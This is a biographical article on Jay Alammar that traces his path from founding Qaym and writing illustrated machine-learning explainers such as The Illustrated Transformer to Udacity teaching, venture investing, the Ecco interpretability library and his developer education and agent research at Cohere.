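# Jay Alammar: his career from machine learning blogger and Udacity course author to Cohere

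## From software engineer to blogger, Udacity course author and investor

Jay Alammar is a software engineer who writes illustrated explanations of machine learning. His best-known work is *The Illustrated Transformer*, a 2018 blog post. According to PyData's *Jay Alammar*, a 2025 speaker biography, he is Director and Engineering Fellow at Cohere, a company that trains language models, and co-author of the book *Hands-On Large Language Models*. In Saudi Arabia, where he founded a company and later worked as an investor, he often appears under the name Jihad Alammar. AstroLabs' *Instructors*, a training company's staff list, uses that name and describes him as both a partner at a venture fund and a "Machine Learning Explainer" formerly of the online school Udacity.

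A few terms come up throughout his work. A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers, mostly by multiplying and adding. Training it means finding the multipliers, called weights, that give good outputs. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a lot of text to predict the next piece of text. It writes by adding its prediction to the input and predicting again. Most LLMs use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. In a transformer, a step called self-attention lets the model use other words in the text while it processes one word. Because a network computes only with numbers, each word is represented by a list of numbers called an embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. Arithmetic on these lists can also reflect meaning. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a list close to the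 one for "queen".

### A founder before a blogger

Alammar earned a computer science degree from the University of Kansas in 2006, according to *Jay Alammar*, an entry on The Org, a website of company organisation charts. *Jihad Al-Ammar* (2024), a profile by the Saudi foundation Mawhiba, reports that his courses did not teach him what he wanted to learn, so he learned web programming and design in his free time. He used those skills to build Qaym, an Arabic-language site for user reviews of restaurants. At first he ran it while working for the company that had sponsored his scholarship, where he was obliged to work. When that obligation ended, he resigned to work on Qaym.

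Qaym's launch date is uncertain. Mawhiba puts it in 2006, while *Jihad Alammar*, a profile on the financial site Zonebourse, says he founded the company with Ziyad Alghannam in 2007. In Wamda's *Entrepreneur in Focus* (2010), Alammar said that he had worked on the site for two years and that two more had passed since the launch, which suggests 2008. His account is the closest to the events, and the earlier dates may mark the start of the work. By 2010 Qaym had 24,000 users.

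He had launched the reviews platform with the bare minimum of features to meet a deadline, and added the rest later. Getting people to contribute was harder. "We had to even translate the word for review in Arabic," he said in Wamda's *Scaling an online reviews platform in Saudi Arabia* (2013). Ten years later, he similarly advised people who want to write about technical subjects to start with something small and not to make their first release a masterwork.

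### Why he started to write

Alammar had meant to learn machine learning for years. In a 2023 interview with What's AI, *Building LLM Apps and the Challenges that come with it*, he traced his interest to a 2010 demonstration of an iPhone app that replaced Spanish text in the camera's view with an English translation, without a server. He knew how hard language and images are for ordinary software, and the demo felt to him like "an alien artifact". But he had no obvious way into the field. People learned this work in research laboratories or inside large companies, and he was "a software person with a laptop", far from Silicon Valley and without a research group.

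Alammar found his way into machine learning in November 2015, when Google released TensorFlow, its software library for the field, as open source. He remembered that a whole industry had grown up around big data after Google published its paper on MapReduce, a method for spreading a computation over many machines. This time Google was giving away the working software as well as the idea. His first post on the subject, *Supercharging Android Apps With TensorFlow*, walked through an example phone app included with the library.

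After some months of learning from tutorials, Alammar wanted something to show for the time, as he said in several later interviews, including *Applied NLP solutions & AI education*, a February 2023 episode of the podcast Practical AI. A written tutorial could be that "artifact", and writing one taught him more than reading did. He estimated that he might get 20% of a new paper by reading it, but when he explained it in public, he went back to the paper and the code to avoid publishing a mistake. When the host of What's AI asked why he had not built a product instead, he answered that after six months a learner may still be unable to train a large model and put it to use. Writing was a middle ground. He also thought of it as a gift to others, because he was grateful to Andrej Karpathy, Andrew Trask and Chris Olah, whose posts had helped him.

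These recollections date from at least seven years later. At the time, he said more simply that beginners needed gentler material than he had found. The two accounts are broadly consistent. He had felt intimidated whenever an explanation opened with a lot of formulas or code, so he wrote the introduction he would have liked to read.

It is also slightly misleading to call Alammar self-taught. He began with Andrew Ng's machine learning course on Coursera, and he thanked six people for reviewing drafts of his first guide to neural networks. He was new to machine learning, but he had been building software and a company for most of a decade.

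### The house-price guide

That guide, *A Visual and Interactive Guide to the Basics of Neural Networks*, begins with a disclaimer ("I'm not a machine learning expert") and the example of a friend who wants to know whether $400,000 is a good price for a 2,000-square-foot house. Three houses in the neighbourhood have sold recently at an average of $180 per square foot, and multiplying 2,000 by 180 gives a predicted price of $360,000. Alammar then tells the reader that this calculation is already a neural network, with one input (the area), one weight (180) and one output (the price).

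The next question is how good the weight is. Alammar applies it to the three houses whose prices he knows, with prices in thousands of dollars:

| Area (sq ft) | Actual price | Predicted price | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,104 | 399.9 | 379 | 21 | 449 |
| 1,600 | 329.9 | 288 | 42 | 1,756 |
| 2,400 | 369 | 432 | −63 | 3,969 |

Squaring removes the minus sign, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel out. The average of the last column, 2,058, is the mean squared error, and training means reducing it.

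To do so, he adds a second adjustable number, the bias, making the formula price = W × area + b. The reader gets two dials, one for W and one for b, and a challenge to bring the error below 799. Adding the bias lowers the smallest possible error from about 2,017, hardly better than with the simple average, to about 447.

Alammar introduces gradient descent, the method that automates the search, only after the reader has turned the dials by hand. The program uses the derivatives of the error to determine in which direction a small change to W or b will reduce it, takes a step that way, and repeats. He sends readers to Ng's course for the calculation, and he later wrote a second part on the mathematics.

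The rest of the guide builds on the same example. A second input, the number of bathrooms, needs a second weight. A simple two-dimensional drawing can no longer show the model, so the reader has to judge it by the error alone. Then the friend labels houses "good" or "bad", and the network must output a probability for each label. It uses softmax, a function that raises the number *e* to the power of each output and divides each result by their total. Outputs of 2 for "good" and 4 for "bad" become probabilities of about 12% and 88%. Alammar truncates the smaller figure to 0.11 and says the larger is eight times as big, though the true ratio is *e*², about 7.4.

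That slip matters less than the example's lack of hidden layers, the intermediate stages that allow a neural network to learn more than a weighted sum of its inputs. Readers learn what a weight is and how training works, but little about why large networks can do so much more than fit a line. Alammar meant the example as preparation for TensorFlow's own beginner tutorial, and it is enough for that. Readers of Reddit's programming forum gave it 312 points.

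### Lessons for Udacity

The blog led to paid work when it prompted Udacity, which sells online programmes of lessons and projects called nanodegrees, to contact him. He told Practical AI that he then spent about two years making lessons, with videos and code examples, for its nanodegrees in deep learning and in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. The Org lists him there from 2017 to 2018, which fits his account if he started early in 2017 and stopped late in 2018.

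He mentions some of the lessons on his blog. At the end of *Visualizing A Neural Machine Translation Model (Mechanics of Seq2seq Models With Attention)*, he says its pictures are early versions of a lesson on attention for the NLP nanodegree. He also made lessons for the machine learning nanodegree on unsupervised learning, in which a program looks for patterns in unlabelled data, and a notebook of code that recommends films based on other viewers' ratings.

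In the post, Alammar explains the translation systems that came before the transformer. These systems had two halves, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder read the source sentence one word at a time and updated a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each word. It then passed the last hidden state to the decoder, which wrote the translation word by word. That one list, typically of 256, 512 or 1,024 numbers, had to represent the whole sentence, so the systems had trouble with long ones.

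Attention, which researchers introduced and refined in papers from 2014 and 2015, removed that bottleneck. The encoder now passes on all of its hidden states, one for each word. Before the decoder writes a word, it scores each state for relevance, turns the scores into proportions with softmax (the same function used to rate the houses), multiplies each state by its proportion and adds up the results. The sum therefore comes mostly from the relevant words. The decoder combines it with its own hidden state to choose the next word, then scores the states again for the following one. Alammar skips over how the model calculates the scores, which is the hardest part to draw.

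The Udacity lesson went further than the post on attention and touched on the transformer, then very new. His work on the course contributed directly to his next explanation of a model on the blog, *The Illustrated Transformer*, which made his name. It opens by referring back to the attention post.

It also changed how he worked. In another interview, Data Science Dojo's *RAG, AI Education & Transformation Within Industry*, he recalled a lunch with Luis Serrano, a mathematician and former Google engineer who also taught at Udacity, where they went over lessons they were each preparing. He said that seeing how Serrano built an explanation was perhaps the biggest single boost to his own method. Around then he also started using Apple's presentation program Keynote, which let him draw and animate much faster than his earlier tools. He largely gave up interactive dials like those in his first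 guide, which had taken a lot of time to make. Students reviewed the videos constantly, and he has said that he misses that feedback.

Alammar told What's AI that "maybe tens of thousands" of people had gone through Udacity's programmes in machine learning, deep learning, NLP and computer vision. His rough estimate covers whole programmes, and other people made much of their content, so the number who took his own lessons is hard to establish. In August 2026, Udacity still listed him as one of four instructors on a programme that includes attention mechanisms.

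### Investor and independent researcher

Alammar also did other work during his teaching years. The Org lists him as an investment principal in 2017 at TAQNIA, a Saudi state-owned technology investment company, but it is the only source for that job. He may have worked in investing earlier, at Mobily Ventures, but only Zonebourse mentions that post, and it gives no dates.

His time at STV, a Riyadh venture capital fund with $500 million to invest, is much better documented. It overlapped with his work at Udacity. A staff list for one Udacity programme, reproduced by My Mooc, describes him as a software engineer, the founder of Qaym and "the Investment Principal at STV", which began operations only in early 2018. The Org lists him as a partner from 2018 to 2020, but 2018 is probably too early for that title, because a 2019 press release on Zawya still calls him a principal. QCon London's speaker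 page and AstroLabs both call him a partner, so he was most likely promoted while at STV.

In its first year, STV assessed more than 500 opportunities and invested close to $100 million, according to a company statement on Zawya, *STV led 2018's largest MENA venture capital round*. Its investments included Unifonic, a platform businesses use to reach customers by text message and voice, and Telfaz11, an online video producer. The Org lists Alammar on the boards of both from 2019 to 2020. STV's statement confirms the investments but does not mention him. His third board seat is certain, because ArabNet's *Mrsool Completes Series A Funding Led by STV and Raed Ventures* reported on 12 March 2019 that he would join the board of Mrsool, a delivery app on which ordinary users act as couriers. Mrsool had 4 million registered users at the end of 2018.

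He kept explaining machine learning while he was a venture investor, and some of his most widely read work comes from that period. He published *The Illustrated Transformer* the year STV opened and his illustrated guide to OpenAI's language model GPT-2 the year after. For his first technical conference talk, at QCon London, he spent about 100 hours over six weeks preparing 200 slides. The talk covered embeddings and how companies such as Airbnb use them to make recommendations.

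According to The Org, he moved from STV to machine learning research and development at Arpeggio in 2020. His single-author paper *Ecco* (Alammar, 2021), on his software for looking inside transformer language models, confirms his affiliation with Arpeggio Research. It appeared in August 2021, the year he joined Cohere. He remained involved in investing, and The Org lists him from 2022 as an adviser and venture partner at another fund, Outliers Venture Capital.

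## How he explains a model: The Illustrated Transformer and the Ecco library

Alammar draws a model while he is still learning how it works. He described this process to What's AI, using *The Illustrated Transformer* as his example. He reads part of the paper and draws what he thinks it means. Often the next paragraph contradicts the drawing, so he draws it again. The post has about 20 pictures, and he estimates that each is the sixth or seventh version. He also checks the drawings against the code before publishing.

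Then he emails the draft to the paper's authors. Their addresses are in the paper, and he is helping to spread their ideas. He recommends this especially to people who live far from Silicon Valley and don't know anyone who works on the models. It worked very well for his 2018 post *The Illustrated Transformer*, where he ends by thanking Illia Polosukhin, Jakob Uszkoreit, Llion Jones, Lukasz Kaiser, Niki Parmar and Noam Shazeer for their feedback. These six and two others wrote *Attention Is All You Need*, the Google paper that introduced the transformer. After publication, readers send corrections, and he adds an update or changes the picture.

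On Practical AI, Alammar advised new writers to imitate people they admire, as the Beatles played covers for years before they had their own sound. He modeled his own work on three people. Andrej Karpathy's article on recurrent neural networks, which process text one word at a time, first convinced him that software could write somewhat coherent text. Andrew Trask built a neural network in 11 or 13 lines of Python (Alammar has given both numbers). He took a style of visual explanation from Chris Olah.

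He also tells writers that they don't have to be experts, and that even a list of the resources that helped them is useful. They can admit that they are still learning, as he does in the transformer post when he says he had never come across self-attention before he read the paper.

Alammar likes to give the whole idea first, then add detail to one part at a time. He found the right amount of detail by explaining the same thing to many people and noticing when their eyes lost focus. The first picture in *The Illustrated Transformer* shows a single box that turns a sentence in one language into a sentence in another. He then opens the box to show six encoders and six decoders. Each encoder has a self-attention layer followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each word separately. He introduces lists of numbers only after this, and matrices later still.

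### Self-attention with two words

He introduces self-attention with the sentence "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired". A person knows at once that "it" means the animal. Self-attention lets the model add some of its representation of "animal" to its representation of "it".

For the arithmetic he switches to a two-word input, "Thinking Machines", and calculates the output for "Thinking". The scores below are an illustration.

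1. Each word starts as an embedding of 512 numbers. The model multiplies it by three matrices, whose values it learned in training, and gets three shorter lists of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value.
2. To score a word's relevance to "Thinking", the model takes the dot product of the query for "Thinking" and that word's key. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the 64 results. Suppose "Thinking" scores 112 against its own key and 96 against the key for "Machines".
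3. It divides both scores by 8, the square root of 64, which gives 14 and 12.
4. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, which add up to 1.
5. The model multiplies each word's value by its weight and adds the results. The output for "Thinking" is 0.88 times its own value plus 0.12 times the value for "Machines".

Alammar doesn't explain the names "query", "key" and "value". He calls them useful abstractions and promises that the calculation will make their roles clear. Princeton University's *Self-attention and Transformers* (2024), a set of lecture slides, compares attention with an ordinary lookup table, in which a query matches one key and returns the value stored under it. In attention, the query matches every key to some degree and returns a blend of all the values.

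The weights are the same as in his house-price guide, where the outputs were 2 and 4, because softmax depends only on the gap between the numbers. The same property explains why the model divides the scores by 8, which Alammar justifies only by mentioning "more stable gradients". Without the division, the gap would be 16 instead of 2, and "Machines" would get a weight of about one in nine million. Small changes to the queries and keys would then barely affect the output, so their gradients would be close to zero.

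In practice the model handles all the words at once. It stacks their queries, keys and values into matrices Q, K and V, with one row per word, and computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √64) V

Transformers train faster than older translation systems in large part because the older systems had to finish one word before starting the next.

The original transformer does the attention calculation eight times in each layer, with eight different sets of matrices. Each set is an attention head. The model joins the eight outputs, each 64 numbers long, into one list of 512 and multiplies it by another matrix. Alammar shows one head that links "it" mostly to "the animal" and another that links it to "tired". When he draws all eight together, he says the picture is harder to interpret.

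### Where the post is inaccurate

Alammar warns readers that he will "oversimplify things a bit", and in a few places the simplification costs accuracy.

The best-known case is the positional encoding. Self-attention alone doesn't account for word order, so the transformer adds a list of numbers to each embedding to mark the word's position. Sine and cosine functions produce these numbers. Alammar's picture put all the sine values in the left half and all the cosine values in the right half. In July 2020 he added a second picture and a note that the paper interweaves the two. He had based the first picture on Tensor2Tensor, Google's own code for the model, so his habit of checking the code caused the difference from the paper. The mistake is minor, since the two layouts contain much the same numbers in a different order and a model can learn to use either.

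He also writes that the positional numbers follow "a specific pattern that the model learns", but the version he draws comes from a fixed formula. The Princeton slides list "not learnable" as one of that version's drawbacks. Learned encodings do exist, and Ribalta and Vázquez note in *Visualization is all you need* that the transformer's creators got similar results with both kinds. Perhaps Alammar meant that the model learns to use the pattern, but a beginner wouldn't read it that way.

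His account of training has a bigger gap. The model outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and training compares these with the right answer. Alammar writes that to compare them "we simply subtract one from the other", then refers readers to cross-entropy, the measure that language models normally use. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word. If one model gives the correct word a probability of 0.01 and another gives it 0.0001, subtracting from 1 gives nearly equal errors of 0.99 and 0.9999, while cross-entropy gives 4.6 and 9.2, a much heavier penalty for the second model. Subtraction is therefore the wrong measure of error, but it does give the right correction to the scores that go into softmax, because the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to those scores is exactly the predicted probability minus the target.

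In another, less noticed slip, Alammar writes that the word at the current position will "clearly" have the highest attention weight. The calculation doesn't require this, and his own illustration for the word "it" shows an attention head that draws mainly on "the animal".

None of this stops a reader from following the main calculation, which is correct. By 2023 Alammar had a different reservation about *The Illustrated Transformer*, which assumes that the reader has finished his previous post, on attention in recurrent networks. In 2018 most people interested in the subject knew those networks, but a newcomer in 2023 could skip them. He told What's AI that he now sends people who want to learn about transformers to an article by Luis Serrano, his former Udacity colleague, who was by then working with him on Cohere's LLM University.

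He had already made a gentler video version, *The Narrated Transformer*, in 2020. In the 2023 interview he started from text generation, which people knew from chatbots, and explained what each half of a transformer layer does. If the input is "Shawshank", the feed-forward network can supply "Redemption", because the two words so often appear together in the training text. Such associations aren't enough to continue a sentence that breaks off after "The chicken did not cross the road because it". The model needs attention to work out what "it" refers to. The 2018 post explains the arithmetic of attention in detail but barely covers what the feed-forward network is for.

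### Readers and other posts

Few people discussed *The Illustrated Transformer* on the forums that Alammar links to. The front page of his blog gives these figures for his main posts, as of October 2025:

| Post | Year | Hacker News points | Reddit points | Languages of translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illustrated Transformer* | 2018 | 65 | 29 | 10 |
| *The Illustrated BERT, ELMo, and co.* | 2018 | 98 | 164 | 7 |
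| *The Illustrated Word2vec* | 2019 | 347 | 151 | 5 |
| *A Visual Intro to NumPy and Data Representation* | 2019 | 366 | 256 | 3 |
| *The Illustrated GPT-2* | 2019 | 64 | 219 | 5 |
| *How GPT3 Works* | 2020 | 397 | 247 | 5 |
| *The Illustrated Stable Diffusion* | 2022 | not given | not given | 2 |

The transformer post has the fewest Reddit points and the most translations. It seems to have gained readers over several years, as the transformer spread, and many came through teaching. Alammar lists courses at Stanford, Harvard, MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon that feature it. Princeton's 2024 slides are direct evidence of this. They reproduce his diagrams for most steps of self-attention, use his heading "The Beast With Many Heads", and include a quiz question on the output for "Thinking", with 0.88 and 0.12 as the right answer.

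Alammar told What's AI in 2023 that the blog had received more than 6 million page views, many of them for posts about transformers. Because these are page views, the number of readers is smaller.

Ribalta and Vázquez, who built their own web guide to the transformer at a university in Barcelona, praised the post for explaining each part thoroughly. They also found it too detailed for some readers, and not interactive. Their interactive charts use real data from a translation model, but their animation of the attention heads is similar to his.

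The other posts apply the same approach to later models and the tools people use with them. The BERT post covers a Google model that developers could download and adapt to their own task with a little more training. In the GPT-2 post, Alammar explains a transformer that generates text using only the decoder half. He reuses the drawings from 2018 so that readers can see what has changed. The word2vec post covers an earlier method of making embeddings. It begins with personality tests, which, like embeddings, describe something complicated with a short list of numbers. The NumPy guide shows how a popular Python library stores tables, images and text as grids of numbers.

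*How GPT3 Works* is a short set of animations he made to remove the "aura of mystery" around OpenAI's model. In November 2022 he published a second version of his explanation of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, with more precise pictures of how noise is added to the training images. He also wrote about RETRO, a DeepMind model that could match GPT-3 at about 4% of its size by looking up information in a database.

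### Ecco

A diagram of the transformer shows what calculations the model performs, but not why a trained model produced one word rather than another. Alammar wrote Ecco, a free Python library, to help answer that question. He introduced it in *Interfaces for Explaining Transformer Language Models* (2020) and described it in a paper for the 2021 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. When a user runs an existing model such as GPT-2 or BERT through Ecco, the library records the model's internal numbers and displays them as interactive pictures. On the project's page, Alammar called Ecco an alpha release of a research project, not ready for production use.

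Ecco's first tool, input saliency, estimates how much each token (a word or part of a word) in the input contributed to the output. Alammar gave the largest version of GPT-2 the text "William Shakespeare was born in the year", and it correctly continued with 1564, as the two tokens "15" and "64". For "15", Ecco assigned 33% of the importance to "Shakespeare", 20% to "William", 22% to "year" and 14% to "born".

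To get these percentages, Ecco calculates how much the score of the chosen token would change with a small change to each number in an input token's embedding. It multiplies each of these derivatives by the number itself, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared products. Finally, it divides each token's result by the total for all the tokens, so the percentages add up to 100%. The method is called gradient × input, and Alammar chose it because Pepa Atanasova and colleagues had found that it did well in comparisons on text classification, although Ecco applies it to text generation.

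The second tool looks for groups of neurons that are active together. A neuron here is one of the intermediate numbers in the feed-forward network. DistilGPT2, a small version of GPT-2, has 18,432 of them, too many to inspect one at a time. Ecco puts their activity in a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. It then approximates this table as the product of two much smaller tables that contain no negative numbers. This method is called non-negative matrix factorisation, and each group it finds is called a factor.

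Alammar had DistilGPT2 continue the sequence "1, 2, 3" and asked for two factors. One was active when the model produced numbers and the other when it produced commas, but the two overlap heavily. The number factor contains 5,449 neurons and the comma factor 8,542, and 4,365 belong to both. The factors also depend on how many the user requests. With five, the number factor split into three, for the start, middle and end of the sequence. On a passage from Dostoevsky, ten factors included one for pronouns and one for commas, and one for adverbs appeared when the number was raised to eighteen.

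Ecco's third tool shows how the model's ranking of possible next tokens changes from layer to layer. Each layer produces a hidden state, the list of numbers that it passes on to the next layer. The model normally converts only the last hidden state into scores for the tokens in its vocabulary, but Ecco converts the earlier ones too. When DistilGPT2 was given "The keys to the cabinet", its first five layers all ranked "is" above "are" as the next word, and only the sixth and last layer ranked the correct "are" higher.

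Alammar credits the layer-by-layer rankings to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, and the factorisation to work by Olah and colleagues on image models. Olah also commented on drafts of Alammar's post and paper. Alammar's contribution was mostly to combine the methods in one tool that runs in an ordinary notebook, and to extend saliency pictures to generated text.

The paper does include one new experiment. Alammar trained small classifiers to identify a word's part of speech from BERT's internal numbers, and he believed he was the first to try this with the feed-forward neurons. In most layers, classifiers trained on the neurons were about as accurate as those trained on the hidden states, but in layer 3 their accuracy was 84.7%, compared with 94.7% for the hidden states. He suggested that different layers might store different parts of the information.

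As a control, he had also trained classifiers on random labels to see how much they could memorise. With the neurons, accuracy on those labels fell from about 78% in layer 1 to about 50% in layer 3, so the classifiers may simply have had more trouble fitting the numbers from layer 3, whatever the labels were.

### What the pictures can establish

Alammar sees Ecco's pictures as a source of ideas to test. In the paper he agrees with the researchers Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos that visualisation can build intuition but should lead to hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. For example, the picture of the comma neurons shows that they are active when the model writes commas, which is a correlation. To find out whether they cause the commas, a researcher would have to switch them off and see whether the commas disappear.

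Another problem is that the examples are hand-picked. In one of Alammar's demonstrations, DistilGPT2 continues a list of European Union countries. He notes that he picked an output with only European countries; other runs included China and Mexico. A saliency picture of the chosen run shows little about how reliably the model continues the list correctly.

The layer rankings also rest on the assumption that the hidden states in the middle of the model use the same numerical code as the last one. Training doesn't guarantee this, so an early layer may contain the right answer in a form that the final conversion can't decode. This may be true of the five layers that ranked "is" above the right answer.

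Later researchers extended this idea. In *VISIT* (2023), Katz and Belinkov also interpreted the attention heads and other internal parts of GPT models as words, and built a tool that shows how information flows between them. Patchscopes, from Google's PAIR research group, instead inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt and has the model put the contents into words. Researchers can use it to study how early layers identify who or what a name refers to.

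*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, published in 2024 by Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, surveyed a range of internal mechanisms that researchers had identified and the techniques for finding them. These findings are progress on the question Alammar built Ecco for, but they are still far from a full explanation of why a model writes what it does.

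## Work at Cohere: helping developers build with language models

Alammar joined Cohere in 2021. The Org lists him first as a partner machine learning engineer, then as Director and Engineering Fellow from 2022. His own accounts support the 2021 date but don't mention the first title. In mid-2023 he told What's AI that he had been with the company for two years. In *Applying massive language models in the real world with Cohere*, a post on his blog, he wrote that he had joined a little less than a year earlier and that his role was to help companies and developers use very large models on real problems.

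Cohere trains LLMs and sells access to them through an API, which lets a customer's program send text to a model and get a result back. One of its founders, Aidan Gomez, co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need*. The company started with generation models, which write text, and embedding models, which turn whole texts into embeddings that other software can search or sort. Customers don't have to run the models themselves. Alammar enjoyed this too, after years of managing memory on graphics processors (GPUs). Companies that can't let their data leave their own systems can run Cohere's models in their own cloud accounts, and this has become a large part of the business. In 2026 the University of Waterloo's *Partnering to lead AI transformation across organizations* described Cohere as a supplier to the public sector and to highly regulated industries, such as finance and health care.

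### Guides, a chatbot and a free course

Alammar's first guides for Cohere each covered one developer task: writing a prompt, summarising text, classifying messages, searching by meaning or fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on examples of a single task. The most technical guide explains how to control the randomness of generated text. With the top-k setting, the program chooses only among the k most likely next tokens. With top-p, it collects the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, then chooses among those. If the four most likely tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, a top-k of 2 leaves two candidates and a top-p of 0.9 leaves three.

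He also wrote Topically, a free library that uses a language model to name groups of short texts, such as emails or headlines. On the project page, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Topically*, he called it a work in progress and committed to maintaining it until at least April 2023. Other tools could already find the groups, including BERTopic, which turns each text into an embedding, shortens the embeddings, groups those that lie close together and picks out each group's typical words. BERTopic's creator, Maarten Grootendorst, was Alammar's first guest on Cohere's interview series Talking Language AI, according to Plushcap's *November 2022 Summaries* (2022), and later became his co-author.

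A more ambitious project was co_search, a chatbot for the messaging service Discord that answers questions by searching the web. Alammar wrote about it in *Building a Search-Based Discord Bot with Language Models* (2022) with Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere who maintained the code. According to LAION's *Cohere Grounded QA*, the system first uses the conversation so far to work out what the user is asking, then searches the internet, identifies the relevant parts of the results and writes an answer from them. It also cites the pages it used. The post came out on 15 September, more than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which at first answered from its training alone.

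On 16 May 2023 Cohere launched LLM University, a free online course by Alammar, Luis Serrano and Meor Amer. Serrano led Cohere's work with outside developers, and Amer had written an illustrated introduction to deep learning. In Cohere's *Introducing LLM University* (2023), Serrano promised analogies and examples instead of formulas, along with code that learners could run. By the end of 2024 the course had about seven modules.

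Alammar and Serrano also taught *Large Language Models with Semantic Search*, a short course for Andrew Ng's education company, DeepLearning.AI. Ng's Coursera class had been Alammar's starting point. The 72-minute course has five code examples, and four of its lessons cover keyword search, dense retrieval, reranking and generating answers. The two men published chapters on the same subjects for LLM University between 26 September and 4 October 2023, according to Cohere's author page for Serrano.

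### A search engine for The Matrix

When people ask Alammar what to build first, he suggests semantic search, which compares the meaning of texts instead of their words. His example on What's AI was a search engine for the Wikipedia page on the film *The Matrix*.

1. The developer splits the page into sentences.
2. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the program stores the lists.
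3. A user asks when the film was released, and the same model turns the question into another list.
4. The program finds the three or five stored lists closest to the question's list and returns their sentences.

If each list had only two numbers, the last step would be like finding the nearest points on a map. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the program measures closeness in much the same way. It can find a sentence about when the film "came out" even though the user wrote "released".

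This method is called dense retrieval. In his conference talk *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Patterns and Best Practices*, Alammar compared it with keyword search, using the query "Brazil to USA travel". A badly tuned keyword system may return an article about going from the USA to Brazil, because all the words match. He warned that not every embedding model suits search. A search model has to place a question near its answer, while a model tuned for general similarity may place it near other questions. One of his early guides for Cohere grouped questions this way to find similar ones in a collection.

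Reranking improves the order of results from an existing search. Suppose a keyword or embedding search finds 100 documents. A reranking model reads the query together with each document and scores its relevance, and the program sorts the documents by score. Developers train the model on pairs of queries and documents, with a target score of 1 if the document answers the query and 0 if it is irrelevant. They can also combine the model's score with other signals, such as how recent a document is.

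A reranker usually judges relevance better than embeddings do, because it processes the full text of both the query and the document. An embedding model has to compress each document into one list of numbers before anyone has entered a query. But reranking is too slow for a large archive. With a million documents, a reranker would have to run a million times for every query, whereas an embedding model processes the documents once, in advance. So developers use the reranker only on the top results of a first search, and it can't recover a document that the first search missed.

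In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the program then puts the best sentences about *The Matrix* into a prompt with the user's question, and a model writes an answer from them. A company can update its information without retraining the model, give different employees access to different documents, and show where an answer came from. If the answer is wrong, a developer can check whether the search or the writing failed. Alammar said many failures happen in the search. If only ten documents fit in the prompt and the right one is eleventh, the model doesn't receive it, which is another reason to rerank. Even with the right document, the model can misstate its contents or add something that isn't there.

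Users also ask messier questions than developers expect. Alammar's example is someone with an essay due tomorrow who considers writing about penguins, settles on dolphins and finally asks where they live. The full message would make a poor search query, so a language model first rewrites it as "where do dolphins live". To compare Nvidia's results in 2020 and 2023, the model may need two separate searches. To find out whether the largest car makers sell electric vehicles, it has to identify them before it can search for each one. If the user only says hello, it shouldn't search at all. The model is now choosing the program's next step, which makes the system a simple AI agent.

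### What he tells developers to do

Alammar's interviews from 2023 and 2024 add up to roughly this procedure:

1. Start from a problem that users have, and choose a way to measure whether the product solves it.
2. Try simple tools first. If the task is to find text with a fixed pattern, an ordinary pattern-matching rule is faster and cheaper than an LLM.
3. If a model might do better, write a prompt with three to five examples of the output, and compare the results with the simple tool's.
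4. If the answers depend on particular documents, add retrieval. A company that already has a search system can start with a reranker, which takes one extra API call.
5. Fine-tune only if this isn't enough and there are 500 to 1,000 labelled examples to train on.

He also advises companies to build a small set of test cases, so that they can compare models and notice when a new version makes something worse. He suggests that their first users be employees who can catch mistakes. He would start with summaries, or with extracting names from contracts, before trying a public chatbot.

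His emphasis on fine-tuning changed. In his post on joining Cohere, he wrote that it "tends to lead to the best results language models can achieve". Around the end of 2024, he told Data Science Dojo that it was an advanced tool to use after trying prompting and RAG. The two statements are compatible, since the method with the best results may not be the best one to try first. He still recommended fine-tuning for unusual jargon or a very specific output format, and for teaching a small model to do a large model's task at lower cost.

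Cohere has a commercial interest in much of this advice. Alammar says that reranking improves search "dramatically", and Cohere sells a reranker as well as embedding models. The DeepLearning.AI course teaches reranking with Cohere's product. The technical case for reranking doesn't depend on Cohere, though, and Alammar often recommends free tools that earn the company nothing. A business would still have to measure the improvement on its own documents.

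### From education to research on agents

For his first few years at Cohere, Alammar mostly taught and advised. The biography Data Science Dojo used for its interview with him says he "advises and educates enterprises and the developer community". In the interview, he said he had worked on education for a while but had recently focused more on research and the next generation of models. The MLST podcast episode *Jay Alammar on LLMs, RAG, and AI Engineering* had already introduced him as an educator and researcher in August 2024.

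The latest biography, in Grootendorst and Alammar's *An Illustrated Guide to AI Agents* (2026), gives the job title he has had since 2022 but describes his work as research to improve how LLMs act as agents and use tools. A tool here is any other program the model can call, such as a search engine or a calculator.

*Command A* (2025), a Cohere technical report, also lists him among its many authors. Command A is a language model with 111 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training. Cohere built it for business uses such as RAG and agents, in 23 languages, and released the weights for non-commercial use. It runs on two GPUs. To save computation on long documents, three out of every four attention layers use only nearby text, and the fourth uses all of it.

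Cohere taught a base model to follow instructions, then made six copies and trained each to specialise in one area: code, safety, RAG, mathematics, multilingual text or long documents. It merged their weights into one model. It then trained six new specialists from the merged model using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, and merged those too. Finally, it adjusted the model's style to human preferences. Training the specialists separately let teams work in parallel and let Cohere change the balance between skills without more training.

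These are some of the scores Cohere reported for Command A, its much smaller model Command R7B, and two competitors:

| Test | Command A | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Command R7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taubench (agents in customer service) | 51.7 | 51.2 | 21.0 | not given |
| BFCL (calling tools) | 63.8 | 72.1 | 51.4 | 52.2 |
| MBPP+ (short programming problems) | 86.2 | 86.5 | 84.4 | 72.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 80.0 | 68.5 | 77.0 | 59.1 |
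| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 50.8 | 53.6 | 50.5 | 26.3 |

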